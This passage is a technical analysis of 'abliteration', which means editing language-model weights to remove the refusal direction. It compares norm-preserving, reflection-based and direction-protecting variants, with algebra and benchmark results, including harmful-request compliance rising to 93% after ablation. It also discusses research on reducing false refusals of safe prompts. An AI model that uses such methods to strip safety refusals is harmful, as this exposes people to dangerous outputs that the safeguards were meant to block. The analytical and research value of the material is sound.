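Lai calls the older subtraction "mathematically unprincipled", which seems unfair, because no smaller change to W, measured by Frobenius norm, would stop it from writing along r. If adding a matrix E to W stops this, then rᵀE must equal −rᵀW, and because r has length one, the Frobenius norm of E can't be smaller than the length of rᵀW. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), which studies how weights grow over many edits to a model, lists the identity that the Frobenius norm of a column vector times a row vector is the product of their lengths. The plain edit subtracts r times rᵀW, so it changes W by exactly the minimum. In the example, it changes W by 1.97, while the norm-preserving edit changes W by 2.10 and leaves half of the component in place.

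The unit magnitude of the removed direction r, which Lai also objects to, does not affect the result. Scaling r to length one makes r rᵀ a projection onto the line through r. For a vector of any other length, the projection formula would divide by its squared length and give the same result.

### Why part of the refusal direction survives

The component that the edited matrix can still write along r is the sum of its rows, each multiplied by rᵢ:

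rᵀW_new = Σ (mᵢ / nᵢ) rᵢ(uᵢ − rᵢc)

Without the factors mᵢ/nᵢ, this sum would be c − c = 0. It would also be zero if all the factors were equal, since a common factor can come outside the sum. A remainder appears when the factors differ, which can happen because the original rows had different lengths or the subtraction shortened some unit rows more than others.

In a matrix with two rows, both effects are large. Removing one of two directions eliminates half the available space, and it shortened the unit rows in the example by 20% and 40%. Even if both original rows had length one, the edit would have left 20% of the component along r. With thousands of rows, each rᵢ is usually tiny, so the subtraction hardly changes any unit row and nearly every nᵢ is close to one.

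Unequal lengths among the original rows can still leave much of the component along r in place, even when there are many rows. If the rows are nearly orthogonal to each other and no single coordinate dominates r, the length of the remainder is roughly the standard deviation of the row lengths, and the length of the original component is their root mean square, with row i weighted by rᵢ² in both. If half of 4,000 rows have length 3, half have length 1 and r is spread evenly, the remainder is about 1/2.24, or 45%, of the original, which is hardly better than in two dimensions. The 3 to 1 ratio is arbitrary, though, and if the row lengths vary by about 10% around their mean, only about 10% of the component survives. Lai doesn't report how much they vary in Gemma 3 12B, but he does report that the edited model answered his harmful test prompts, so any remainder was too small to bring refusal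 back on those prompts.

The edit can also be read as removing the wrong direction. If we ignore N, which is close to the identity in a large matrix, the edited matrix is M(I − r rᵀ)M⁻¹W. This matrix has no output along M⁻¹r, which is r with each coordinate divided by the length of the matching row. Coordinates with short rows therefore get extra weight. When all the row lengths are equal, M⁻¹r points the same way as r. Otherwise, the edit completely removes M⁻¹r but only partly removes r, the refusal direction that Lai measured.

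One could avoid most of this by first subtracting the component along r from W itself, as plain orthogonalization does, and then rescaling each row to its old length. In the 4,000-row example, the subtraction would change the row lengths by less than 0.1%, so restoring them would bring back only about 0.03% of the component along r. This difference doesn't appear in the two-row example, where both orders leave exactly 1.00.

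No edit that keeps the lengths of those two rows could do better. For the matrix to write nothing along r, the vectors rᵢ × (row i) must add up to zero. Their lengths are fixed at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the length of their sum is at least 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.00. With thousands of rows, the vectors can add up to zero unless one is longer than all the others combined. A large matrix can therefore usually keep every row length and still write nothing along r, but Lai's formula doesn't generally find such a matrix.

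Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* includes a control condition designed for models with output normalisation. The control restores row lengths using only changes that can't reintroduce the direction being removed, so it restores them less exactly.

The rescaling also weakens the October refinement. Plain orthogonalization against a projected direction leaves what the matrix writes along the harmless mean unchanged. The norm-preserving edit instead subtracts a multiple of Mr, which may not be orthogonal to the mean. If the harmless mean in the example points along a = (0.8, −0.6), then aᵀW is (2.4, −0.6) in the original matrix. The plain edit leaves this unchanged, but the norm-preserving edit changes it to (2.4, −1.8).

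An early comment under the November post, presumably by Lai, describes both refinements as ways to minimize disturbance along and near the harmless direction. Algebraically, the second refinement partly undoes what the first guarantees. The damage should usually be small in a large matrix, because the overlap between a and Mr is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel if row length is unrelated to their sign. But a few very large coordinates in the harmless mean could prevent that cancellation.

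### Do later layers expect the old row lengths?

Lai keeps the lengths to maintain the relative scale of activations that the model's normalization layers "were trained to expect". He thinks this will reduce accidental damage to reasoning. Young similarly says that the edit changes direction rather than scale, so activation sizes stay within the range the model was trained on.

RMSNorm cancels the length of its input, so it doesn't depend on a particular scale. But training fitted its gains, and the matrices applied to the normalized stream, to activations in which some coordinates are typically larger than others and each layer contributes a certain share of the stream. An edit that disturbed the relative sizes of the coordinates or the layers' shares could plausibly damage the model.

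Row lengths are a rough guide to the size of the output coordinates. If the entries of the layer's internal vector t were uncorrelated and equally large on average, the typical size of output coordinate i would be proportional to mᵢ, so keeping mᵢ would preserve that coordinate's scale. But some MLP neurons fire often and strongly, others fire rarely, and many fire together. Two rows of the same length can therefore produce outputs of very different sizes, depending on which neurons they weight most, and changing a row's direction can change the typical size of its output even if its length stays the same.

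The guide is least reliable on the prompts the edit is meant to affect. Suppose that on a harmful prompt, half of the squared length of a layer's output lies along r. Removing that component shortens the output to 71% of its former length. In a large matrix, restoring the row lengths barely changes this, because the factors 1/nᵢ are very close to one. Any length that Lai's edit preserves here comes mainly from the component along r that it failed to remove, or from what it adds in other directions. On harmless prompts the layer probably writes less along r, so there is less lost length to restore.

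The plain edit changes the length of most rows very little, so the restoration has little to correct. The edit reduces the squared Frobenius norm of W by the squared length of rᵀW. If a matrix with 4,000 rows writes about as much along r as along any other direction, this reduction is one part in 4,000, and the norm falls by about 0.01%. If the squared component along r were 20 times the average, the norm would still fall by only 0.25%.

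A few rows could be exceptions. Row i changes by |rᵢ| times the length of rᵀW, which may be large compared with the row if r is concentrated in that coordinate or if the row is unusually short. Lai thinks keeping the magnitudes was probably important in Gemma 3 12B because the model has extremely large activations in some coordinates. This is a better argument than the general one about normalization layers. It would be easy to check by comparing the row lengths before and after a plain edit, but Lai doesn't give them.

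Lai's edited Gemma model also scored higher on a public leaderboard than his earlier versions. He concludes from the method's success that the refusal direction alone is critical, rather than the direction "entangled with magnitude effects". That conclusion needs a comparison in which only the magnitudes differ. The norm-preserving edit also tilts the direction being removed and leaves part of r in place, and this weaker removal might preserve capability by itself. Running three edits on the same layers would separate these possibilities: plain orthogonalization, plain orthogonalization followed by restored lengths, and Lai's version. If Lai's version outperformed plain orthogonalization but restoring the lengths alone did not, keeping the lengths would explain little of the benefit.

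### What DoRA adds

Splitting weights into lengths and directions is an established technique in model training. The method most similar to Lai's edit is DoRA, a fine-tuning method that a commenter mentioned under his post. The commenter fine-tunes abliterated models with DoRA, hoping to correct the directions without letting the lengths drift, but offers this as a hypothesis and gives no measurements.

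DoRA is a variant of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. In *DoRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They fine-tuned VL-BART, a model that handles images and text, on four tasks. They split each weight matrix into column lengths and unit columns and compared how the two parts changed during training.

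Larger changes in direction tended to accompany larger changes in length under LoRA (correlation 0.83), but smaller ones under full fine-tuning (−0.62). Liu and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning can change either length or direction a lot while hardly changing the other, and that LoRA struggles to do this. DoRA trains the length of each column separately and uses a LoRA correction for the directions. Its correlation was −0.31, and it raised the average score on eight commonsense reasoning tests from LoRA's 74.7% to 78.4% on LLaMA 7B and from 80.8% to 85.2% on Llama 3 8B.

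These results support adjusting length and direction separately, but they give little support to freezing the lengths. DoRA starts from the original lengths but then trains them, and a negative correlation means that full fine-tuning sometimes changed lengths a lot while changing directions only a little. The comparison also covered query and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, whereas abliteration edits matrices that write to it. Finally, the optimizer can use the loss to correct a poor combination of length and direction during training, but Lai's formula is applied once and nothing corrects the result afterwards.

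In DoRA, Liu and colleagues separate the length of each column from its direction. *BoRA* (2024) treats this as a limitation and adds a second set of adjustable magnitudes for the rows. Some later descriptions of DoRA put the magnitudes on rows, so the difference may partly be one of convention. *MAP* (2025) objects that splitting a matrix's direction into separate columns "lacks a clear theoretical grounding in matrix analysis".

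The same objection applies to rows, and a rotation can illustrate it for matrices that write to the residual stream. Suppose we fold the gains of every RMSNorm into the matrices that read the stream, then apply a fixed rotation to everything that writes to the stream and reverse it in everything that reads from it. RMSNorm without gains rescales a vector based only on its length, which a rotation doesn't change, so the rotated model gives exactly the same answers as the original. The two models also remain equivalent after plain orthogonalization, as long as r is rotated too.

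Two models that differ only by a rotation behave identically, but the norm-preserving edit can make them behave differently. Rotating the two-row example by 45 degrees gives both rows a length of 2.24. After Lai's edit, the rotated matrix can still write 1.90 along the rotated refusal direction, compared with 1.00 for the unrotated matrix. In a large matrix, a random rotation would usually have the opposite effect, because it would make the row lengths nearly equal and the edit would then leave almost nothing along r.

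Anyone arguing for preserving row lengths therefore has to explain why the model's coordinates matter, and DoRA's results don't show why. Row lengths may still be meaningful, because training takes place in one particular set of coordinates, and the extreme activations that Lai found in Gemma 3 suggest that a few of those coordinates have special roles.

### What norm growth in knowledge editing adds

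Research on editing a model's factual knowledge gives better evidence that the scale of a writing matrix matters. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit insert a new fact by altering the MLP down-projections of a few layers, one of the two kinds of matrix that abliteration edits. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 such edits in batches of 100 and tracked the Frobenius norms of the edited matrices.

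In Llama 3 8B, the norms rose with every update, reaching about twice their original size with AlphaEdit and more than ten times with MEMIT. As a result, the edited layers contributed a larger share of the residual stream. The last of the five edited layers originally accounted for about 1% of the summed lengths of all the layers' outputs. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and under MEMIT the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", meaning that the new facts prevail partly because the edited layers' outputs outweigh those of the other layers. They suggest that the same effect causes the loss of general ability, since other tasks need information from those other layers.

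To test this, they added a penalty on the growth of the edited matrix to MEMIT's objective. After 10,000 edits, a combined score for inserting facts without disturbing related ones rose from 50.1 to 71.9 in Llama 3 8B, and the model kept its general abilities for longer. The best results in that model also required stopping an earlier part of the procedure sooner, to keep it from overfitting the new facts. The penalty helped AlphaEdit and a third method, EMMET, much less.

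The experiment is good evidence that badly changing the balance between layers can harm a model. It is much weaker evidence about abliteration, mainly because of the size of the change. Doubling a matrix or scaling it up tenfold is a far larger change than reducing its norm by a fraction of a percent. The sign of the change also differs, since plain orthogonalization can only shrink the Frobenius norm, and a layer that shrinks slightly can't overwhelm the others.

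Knowledge editing also accumulates changes over many updates, while Lai's procedure edits each matrix once. Later work still focuses on accumulation. For example, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives upper bounds on how fast the Frobenius norm can grow under three rules for making successive edits. Such bounds are of little use for analyzing a single subtraction that reduces the norm.

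Gupta and colleagues also used a different remedy, which penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the edited matrix and the original. This penalty discourages any change to the weights, whether or not a row changes length. If the same standard were applied to abliteration and r had to be removed completely, the best edit would be plain orthogonalization, because it changes the weights the least. So the study supports Lai's concern about scale in a general way, but its remedy favors the edit he was trying to replace.

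### Storing the edit in an adapter

Lai says that the ablation can still be carried out as a rank-1 modification, meaning that the change to the matrix is a single column vector times a single row vector. That is true of the subtraction from the unit rows. The complete change to W has a second part:

W_new − W = (N⁻¹ − I)W − N⁻¹M r c

The last term has rank one. The first multiplies each row of W by its own small factor and generally isn't low-rank. In the two-row example, the full change has rows (−0.6, −1.8) and (−0.8, −0.4). These aren't parallel, so the change has rank two, the maximum for a 2×2 matrix.

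This makes no difference when a program writes out the full new matrix, but Heretic stores each edit in a LoRA adapter, which can hold only low-rank changes. According to Young, Heretic 2.0 approximates the full norm-preserving change with a rank-three adapter, so it restores the row lengths only approximately.

How much a low-rank adapter loses depends on how the restoration is spread across the rows. If one or two rows account for nearly all of it, rank three is enough, with one rank for the subtraction and one for each of those rows. If it consists of tiny corrections to thousands of rows, the adapter will miss most of them, but each is too small to matter much by itself.

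## Reflection as an alternative to projection

The norm-preserving edit keeps the length of each row of a writing matrix, but the matrix's output vectors can still change length. In March 2026, Lai tried an edit that preserves the lengths of those vectors exactly, which he called Orthogonal Reflection Bounded Ablation (ORBA). It reverses the sign of the component along the refusal direction instead of removing that component. Lai applied it to Gemma 3 12B and reported a negative result.

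### Reversing a component instead of removing it

ORBA uses a Householder reflection, which for a direction u of length one is the matrix

H = I − 2uuᵀ

Reflection maps a vector x to x − 2u(u·x), where u is the unit refusal direction. Projection subtracts the component along u once, which removes it, while reflection subtracts it twice, which reverses its sign. With u = (0, 1), projection takes the activation (3, 2) to (3, 0), shortening it from 3.61 to 3. Reflection takes it to (3, −2), which still has length 3.61. Reflection preserves the length of any vector because the squared length is the square of the component along u plus the squared length of the rest, and changing the component's sign doesn't change its square.

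A second reflection restores the original vector:

HH = I − 4uuᵀ + 4u(uᵀu)uᵀ = I

*Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026), which uses reflections in graph neural networks, proves both properties and notes that H does not change any direction orthogonal to u. A reflection therefore loses no information, unlike a projection.

Reflecting a writing matrix gives HW = W − 2uuᵀW, which is plain orthogonalization with the subtraction doubled. The two-row matrix that illustrated the norm-preserving edit has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Reflecting it along r = (0.6, 0.8) changes the rows to (0.84, −0.96) and (−2.88, −0.28). The columns still have lengths 3 and 1, the singular values are still 3 and 1, and every input produces an output of the same length as before. The norm-preserving edit kept none of these properties, but it did keep the row lengths, which reflection changes from 3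 and 1 to 1.28 and 2.89. For a unit-length input, the reflected matrix can still write up to 1.97 along r, as the original could, but with the opposite sign.

No linear edit of this kind can preserve the length of every output and also remove the refusal component. A linear map that preserves the length of every vector is invertible, so its outputs fill the whole space. If a writing matrix could produce any vector before such an edit, it can still do so afterwards, including vectors along r.

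Reflecting every source of the residual stream along the same u would make the whole stream a mirror image of what the same layer outputs would otherwise have produced. With the gains folded into the matrices that read the stream, RMSNorm scales a vector and its mirror image by the same factor. The edited model would therefore behave like the original, except that every layer would read the component along u at full strength but with the wrong sign.

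### Where the reflection sends the two means

Lai's post on ORBA uses the difference of means as the normal of the reflection, the vector along which it flips. This reflection swaps the harmful and harmless means only when they have equal length. For example, if the harmful mean is (3, 4) and the harmless mean is (5, 0), both have length 5, and the reflection sends each to the other. If the lengths differ, no reflection can swap the means, since a reflection can't change a length. With a harmful mean of (3, 2) and a harmless mean of (4, 0), the reflection sends the harmful mean to (3.4, 1.2) and the harmless mean to (2.4, 3.2). Scaling both means to length one before subtracting would at least make the reflection swap their directions.

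Exactly exchanging the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts would be a strange goal for abliteration. Harmless prompts would get the average activation of harmful ones, so the edited model might start refusing ordinary questions. Plain ablation along r also moves the harmless mean, but only half as far.

Orthogonalizing the direction against the harmless mean first avoids the exchange. With p = (0, 1), the harmless mean stays at (4, 0) and the harmful mean moves to (3, −2), on the other side of the horizontal axis, where neither kind of prompt had its average. The two means are as far apart as before, because a reflection preserves distances as well as lengths. Later layers could in principle still tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which fits one of Lai's aims for ORBA, to stop the refusals while keeping the model's knowledge of what is harmful.

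The post also prints an interpolation formula controlled by an angle, which removes the component fully only when the angle is 90 degrees. The simplest formula with this property is

I − (1 − cos θ)uuᵀ

The formula multiplies the component along u by cos θ. At 0 degrees nothing changes, and at 180 degrees the result is the full reflection. At 60 degrees, (3, 2) becomes (3, 1), and at 120 degrees it becomes (3, −1). Only 0 and 180 degrees preserve length, and neither removes the component. The formula removes it only at 90 degrees, where it is the ordinary projection that ORBA was supposed to improve on.

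### The result in Gemma 3

The reflected model intermittently produced wrong tokens, and its text drifted in meaning. The hosting company's page for the model, Featherless' *gemma-3-12b-it-orthogonal-reflection-bounded-ablation-v3-12B* (2026), also reports that it tends to repeat itself and describes it as a research artifact unsuitable for production. These faults remained despite the clipping of extreme activation values, which the page describes as crucial for limiting glitches. Lai kept MPOA, his combination of the projected and norm-preserving edits, as a sound operating point.

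His explanation is that models tolerate a missing component better than a reversed one, since normalization can compensate for lost magnitude but not for a flipped sign. In the two-coordinate example, RMSNorm with gains of one turns the original activation (3, 2) into about (1.18, 0.78). The next layer instead receives about (1.41, 0) after projection and (1.18, −0.78) after reflection. Unlike projection, reflection preserves the first coordinate, but it moves the layer's input almost twice as far from the original.

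Setting the component to zero probably also keeps activations closer to those in training than reversing it does. In Gemma 3, the refusal direction has cosines of opposite sign with the harmful and harmless means, so a component of zero lies between two ordinary values. After projection against the harmless mean, a reversed harmful component lies outside that range, where later layers may have had little training.

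Normalization does not fully absorb the lost length, though. RMSNorm divides each activation by its shortened length, so the activations that lost the most have their remaining components scaled up the most. Dang and Ngo prove that removing the difference of means makes the harmful and harmless averages equal before normalization, but that making them equal afterward generally requires removing a different direction. That direction is also a difference of means, but with each activation weighted by the inverse of its length after ablation.

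Little evidence supports Lai's verdict. His post includes example outputs but no benchmark table, and no later benchmark seems to have compared ORBA with MPOA. One damaged model is enough to conclude that this edit went wrong, but not to tell whether the sign reversal caused the damage or whether editing fewer layers or using a better direction would have prevented it.

Five days after the reflected model, Lai published a companion version. Featherless' *gemma-3-12b-it-orthogonal-reflection-bounded-ablation-v4-12B* (2026) describes it as combining reflection and directional steering with a clamp on the length of each row. The clamp makes sense as a repair because reflection changes row lengths. But after the rows are rescaled separately, the edit is no longer an exact reflection and no longer preserves output lengths. The page recommends this version for practical use but gives no scores.

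### Rotating activations while the model runs

Preserving length has a better record in activation steering, which changes a model's activations during inference but not its weights. The usual method, activation addition, changes both the direction and the length of an activation, whereas a rotation changes only the direction.

Pham and Nguyen (2024) proposed an early version in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They observed that activations within a layer have roughly the same length, whether the model is processing a true answer or a false one, and argued that edits should preserve that length. For each edited layer, they trained a linear classifier to separate activations on true answers from those on false ones. At inference, the method leaves an activation alone if the classifier labels it true. Otherwise, it reflects the activation across the classifier's boundary, then rotates the original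 activation in the plane containing both, by an angle that a small trained network predicts.

Pham and Nguyen also tested the reflection without the learned angle. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which each model ranked the one correct answer first. The standard errors are about 2.3 to 2.5 points.

| Model | Unedited | Reflection only | Reflection and learned angle |
|---|---|---|---|
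| Llama 2 7B | 29.58 | 30.07 | 51.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.43 | 35.94 | 52.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.28 | 53.79 | 55.01 |

Reflection alone had no measurable effect, though it preserves length as well as the full method does. The gains in the two Llama models came from choosing the angle. One likely reason is that how far a reflection turns an activation depends on the activation's original angle to the normal. An activation with a cosine of 0.1 to the normal turns by only about 11 degrees, whether or not that is enough to change the answer.

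The full method barely affected fluency. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next word, stayed within 0.01 of 11.96. Adding a fixed vector at its recommended strength raised perplexity from 11.95 to 17.05. Pham and Nguyen attribute their method's result to preserving the lengths of activations. But their angle network also learned to return zero for activations that need no correction, so the method may have done little on Wikipedia text.

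*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) removes the need for training. It takes the difference between the average activations on correct and incorrect answers, scales it to length one, and uses it as a target direction. It then rotates each activation toward the target along the shortest arc. If the angle between them is θ, a strength of t rotates the activation by tθ. A gate sets t separately for each token, leaving activations unchanged when they already point toward the correct side and rotating them further the more they point away.

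In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on the same TruthfulQA measure from 34.15% to 49.95%, while the best competing steering method reached 38.53%. Accuracy also rose from 83% to 95% on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and from 74.72% to 89.08% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 60.60% to 62.05%.

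Both the rotation and the gate seem to contribute to this. You et al. compared ungated rotation with ungated addition at settings that reduced the variety of the activations by about the same amount, and rotation was 8 to 10% more accurate, which suggests that the geometry itself helps. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, the quality of free-form answers fell sharply when they rotated strongly without the gate, and it stayed stable with the gate on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which reused the method for a different question, warns that some of its rotation results mix the two effects and that it does not include the ungated version that would separate them.

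You et al. also showed that rotating an activation can degrade the output even when its length is preserved. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they increased the maximum rotation step by step at one layer, keeping every activation at its original length. Between half strength and full strength, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 33.90% to 46.15%, but the share of free-form answers that a judge model rated informative fell from 91.71% to 11.73%. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) reach a compatible conclusion from seven models. Direction carries most of the information about a concept, but length still affects the stability of the steering and its downstream effects, so preserving length may well help.

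Of these experiments, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) is the most closely related to refusal, though it steers models to resist harmful requests, whereas abliteration suppresses refusal. It compares a length-preserving rotation with an additive update matched to it. Both left activations on benign prompts mostly unchanged, and the rotation defended against harmful prompts more often.

### Why these gains may not carry over to weights

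An intervention on a running model can depend on each activation, while a weight edit has to apply one linear map to every prompt. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a fixed plane and tests this on refusal. According to the formula given in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the method keeps the length of the activation's part in the plane and points that part at a chosen angle from the refusal direction. At 90 degrees, with refusal along (0, 1), the activation (3, 2) becomes (3.61, 0). This removes the refusal component and preserves the length, which no linear map can do for every vector. The method does it by computing the length of each activation's part in the plane, which a weight matrix can't compute.

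The drawback is that (−3, 2) also becomes (3.61, 0). *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* found that the method improved sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by only 2.2 points on average. The paper attributes the small gain to sending every activation to the same angle whatever the prompt, which it treats as good enough for a yes-or-no behavior like refusal.

*Selective Steering* (2026) uses a rotation matrix to turn every activation by the same angle within a plane, and proves that this preserves length. Since rotation is linear, one could multiply a writing matrix by it. But if the second coordinate is the refusal component, turning (3, 2) clockwise by 90 degrees gives (2, −3). The old refusal component of 2 moves to the first axis, and the 3 from the first axis becomes a new refusal component of −3.

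The number of edited layers also differs. In Llama 3.1 8B, You et al. got their best results from rotating at two or three layers. With four layers, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 47.13% to 41.37%, and free-form answers also got worse. Lai's earlier edits to Gemma covered well over half of its layers.

Activation steering usually rotates the whole residual stream at a layer, while a reflected writing matrix changes only what one layer adds to it. Reflection preserves the length of that layer's contribution, but the length of the stream can still change. Suppose the unedited layers have written (3, 1) and another layer adds (0, 1) before it is edited, for a total of (3, 2), which has length 3.61. Reflecting that layer's contribution along (0, 1) gives (3, 1) + (0, −1) = (3, 0), which has length 3. Projecting out (0, 1) instead leaves (3, 1), which has length 3.16, so reflection shortens the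 stream more than projection does here.

In this case the reflection happens to cancel the refusal component that the unedited layers left, which projection can't do. But if the edited layer would have written (0, 3) on another prompt, reflection would produce (3, −2), while projection would again leave (3, 1). The same weights would then remove the component on one prompt and reverse it on another. This could be why the faults in Lai's model were intermittent, but nobody seems to have measured the component in that model.

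## Protecting more than the harmless mean

Reflection and rotation change what happens to the component along the refusal direction. Another way to limit damage is to choose the ablated direction more carefully, as Lai did when he made it orthogonal to the harmless mean by subtracting its projection onto that mean. Ablating a direction leaves an activation's component along every orthogonal vector unchanged, so the same subtraction can protect vectors other than the harmless mean.

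### Protecting refusal itself

Chat models sometimes refuse safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, for example by declining to explain how to kill a Python process. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the subtraction to stop these false refusals while keeping the refusals of harmful requests, which abliteration aims to remove.

They computed two differences of means, using 128 prompts of each kind. The true-refusal vector v is the ordinary refusal direction, scaled to length one. The false-refusal vector w is the mean over safe prompts that the model tends to refuse, minus the harmless mean. They then subtracted from w some or all of its component along v:

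w′ = w − λ(v·w)v

At λ = 1, w′ is orthogonal to v. Lai's October formula has the same form, with the refusal direction in place of w and the harmless mean in place of v. Lai uses it to protect ordinary behavior while removing refusal, but Wang and colleagues want to keep refusal and remove something close to it.

Suppose the harmless mean is (4, 0, 0), the harmful mean is (4, 3, 0) and the mean over falsely refused prompts is (4, 1, 2). Then v = (0, 1, 0) and w = (0, 1, 2). Ablating w directly reduces the harmful mean's component along v from 3 to 2.4. With λ = 1, w′ is (0, 0, 2), and ablating it leaves the harmful mean unchanged. The mean over falsely refused prompts moves to (4, 1, 0), so it keeps a refusal component of 1 along v. Lowering λ to 0.6 reduces that component to 0.58, but also reduces the harmful mean's component slightly, to 2.88.

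The subtraction made a large difference in Llama 2 7B. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with.

| Ablated direction | Harmful requests | Safe requests that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| True refusal | 93.0 | 100 |
| False refusal, before subtraction | 46.1 | 100 |
| False refusal, after subtraction | 3.1 | 65.6 |

Across five models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, compliance with this kind of safe request rose by 13 to 51 percentage points, and MMLU scores changed by less than one point. The safe requests came from the same benchmark as the prompts used to compute w. On OKTest, a separate set of safe prompts, no model gained more than 6 points and two lost a point. Compliance with harmful requests, as measured by a classifier, also rose from 1.6% to 5.4% in Llama 2 7B and from 3.1% to 6.1% in Llama 3 8B.

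As expected, lowering λ reduced refusal of borderline requests. At λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8 it offered help but advised against removing the heads, and at 0.6 it gave instructions.

Some of the protection could come from using a direction measured at a different depth rather than from orthogonality. Wang and colleagues did the subtraction at every layer and then chose the most effective candidate. In Llama 3 8B, the best true-refusal candidates were at layer 13, while the best false-refusal candidates were mostly at layer 24 by the time λ reached 0.6.

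The guarantee also differs from Lai's. Since v is a difference of means, w′·v = 0 implies that w′·μ_H = w′·μ_A, so ablating w′ can move the harmful and harmless means but shifts both by the same amount, preserving the gap between them. Lai's projection instead keeps the harmless mean fixed and allows the gap to shrink.

### Several protected directions at once

In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) argues that the refusal direction mixes refusal with unrelated features such as coding, logic and the grammar of negative commands. He measures each feature as a difference of means between two lists of prompts, typically 10 to 15 each. He calls the capabilities "shields" and the stylistic features "confounds", and removes both from the refusal direction. He leaves in a third group of features that represent refusal-related concepts, including deception and privacy.

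If the shields and confounds form the columns of a matrix A, the cleaned direction is

r̃ = r − Aŵ, where ŵ minimizes ‖r − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Without the penalty λ, r̃ would be orthogonal to every column of A. If the harmless mean were the only column, r̃ would then be Lai's projected direction. The penalty keeps the weights from becoming very large when two features are nearly parallel, but it leaves some overlap between r̃ and the features. For a single feature of length one, the fraction of the original overlap that remains is λ/(1 + λ), or about 9% when λ = 0.1.

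Cristofano compared standard ablation with his method on five models, measuring the KL divergence between next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text before and after the edit.

| Model | Refusals, unedited | Refusals, standard | Refusals, cleaned | KL, standard | KL, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.088 | 0.044 |
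| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.8% | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.337 | 0.016 |
| Ministral 3B | 95.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.097 | 0.018 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0% | 0.723 | 0.026 |

The cleaned edit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 0.06, compared with up to 1.57 for the standard edit. Its perplexity on mathematics problems rose by at most 0.044, and its perplexity on programming problems fell in all five models. However, Cristofano gives no mathematics or programming figures for the standard edit, and predicting the text of a worked solution is easier than solving the problem.

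The cleaning may not explain these striking differences. Cristofano's method also works in several passes, each time adding to the harmful set the prompts that the model still refuses, and it scales the strength of the edit at each layer. He doesn't say whether the standard edit also used repeated passes and per-layer scaling.

The cleaning also looks small in the one case he describes in detail. At layer 25 of Qwen3-VL 2B, the features accounted for about 3.5% of the refusal direction's variance on the first pass. Subtracting that much can turn the direction by at most about 11 degrees. That could still matter if ordinary activations have very large components along the part removed. But the features are differences of means, so making the direction orthogonal to them doesn't keep the harmless mean fixed. A fair test would ablate r, r̃ and Lai's projected direction in the same layers, at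 the same strength and in a single pass.

Cristofano acknowledges that his hand-picked list may miss features that matter. His theoretical argument that the method preserves capability has the same weakness because it assumes that capability depends mainly on the directions in the list.

### Removing a concept while keeping a label

When protected directions are subtracted from r, any difference between harmful and harmless prompts along those directions stays in the model. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) shows how to avoid this when editing activations. Its method, SPLICE, removes one concept z completely while preserving the activations' covariance with a chosen label y.

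The covariance Σ_xy records how each coordinate of the activation x varies with y. For a yes-or-no label, it points along the difference between the average "yes" activation and the average "no" activation. If z marks whether a prompt is harmful, Σ_xz therefore points along the refusal direction. SPLICE looks for a projection P with

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The first condition, which prevents any linear classifier from predicting z from the edited activations, comes from an earlier method called LEACE; the second is new.

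An orthogonal projection generally can't meet both conditions, but an oblique one can, because it measures a component along one direction and subtracts a multiple of another. To remove r and protect a single vector b, let p be r minus its component along b. Then

Px = x − r(p·x)/(p·r)

Setting x = r gives zero, and setting x = b gives b, since p·b = 0. This method measures along p and subtracts along r, whereas plain ablation uses r for both and Lai's projection uses p for both.

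Applying the formula to the harmless mean would fix a shortcoming of Lai's projection, which leaves the two means with different lengths. With a harmless mean of (4, 0) and a harmful mean of (3, 2), the oblique projection sends both to (4, 0), as affine editing does. Unlike affine editing, it adds no constant, so it could be built into a writing matrix. However, SPLICE was designed for activations, and no published work seems to have tested such an edit for abliteration.

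However, an oblique projection stretches some activations, by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between r and b. This maximum is about 1.12 in this example, where c is −0.45, but 3.2 when c is 0.95. If r lies along b, or within the span of several protected vectors, no projection can remove r and leave all the protected vectors unchanged.

Preserving the harmless mean does not guarantee preserving a covariance, or the reverse. Lai's projection keeps the harmless mean at (4, 0) but merges chemistry prompts at (4, 1) with an equal number of other harmless prompts at (4, −1). An oblique projection that preserves covariance with the chemistry label sends the two groups to (0, 9) and (0, 7). This keeps them two units apart but moves their mean to (0, 8), though adding a constant could move it back. No linear map in this two-coordinate example can preserve both the mean and the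 covariance while removing r, but such a map usually exists when there are thousands of coordinates.

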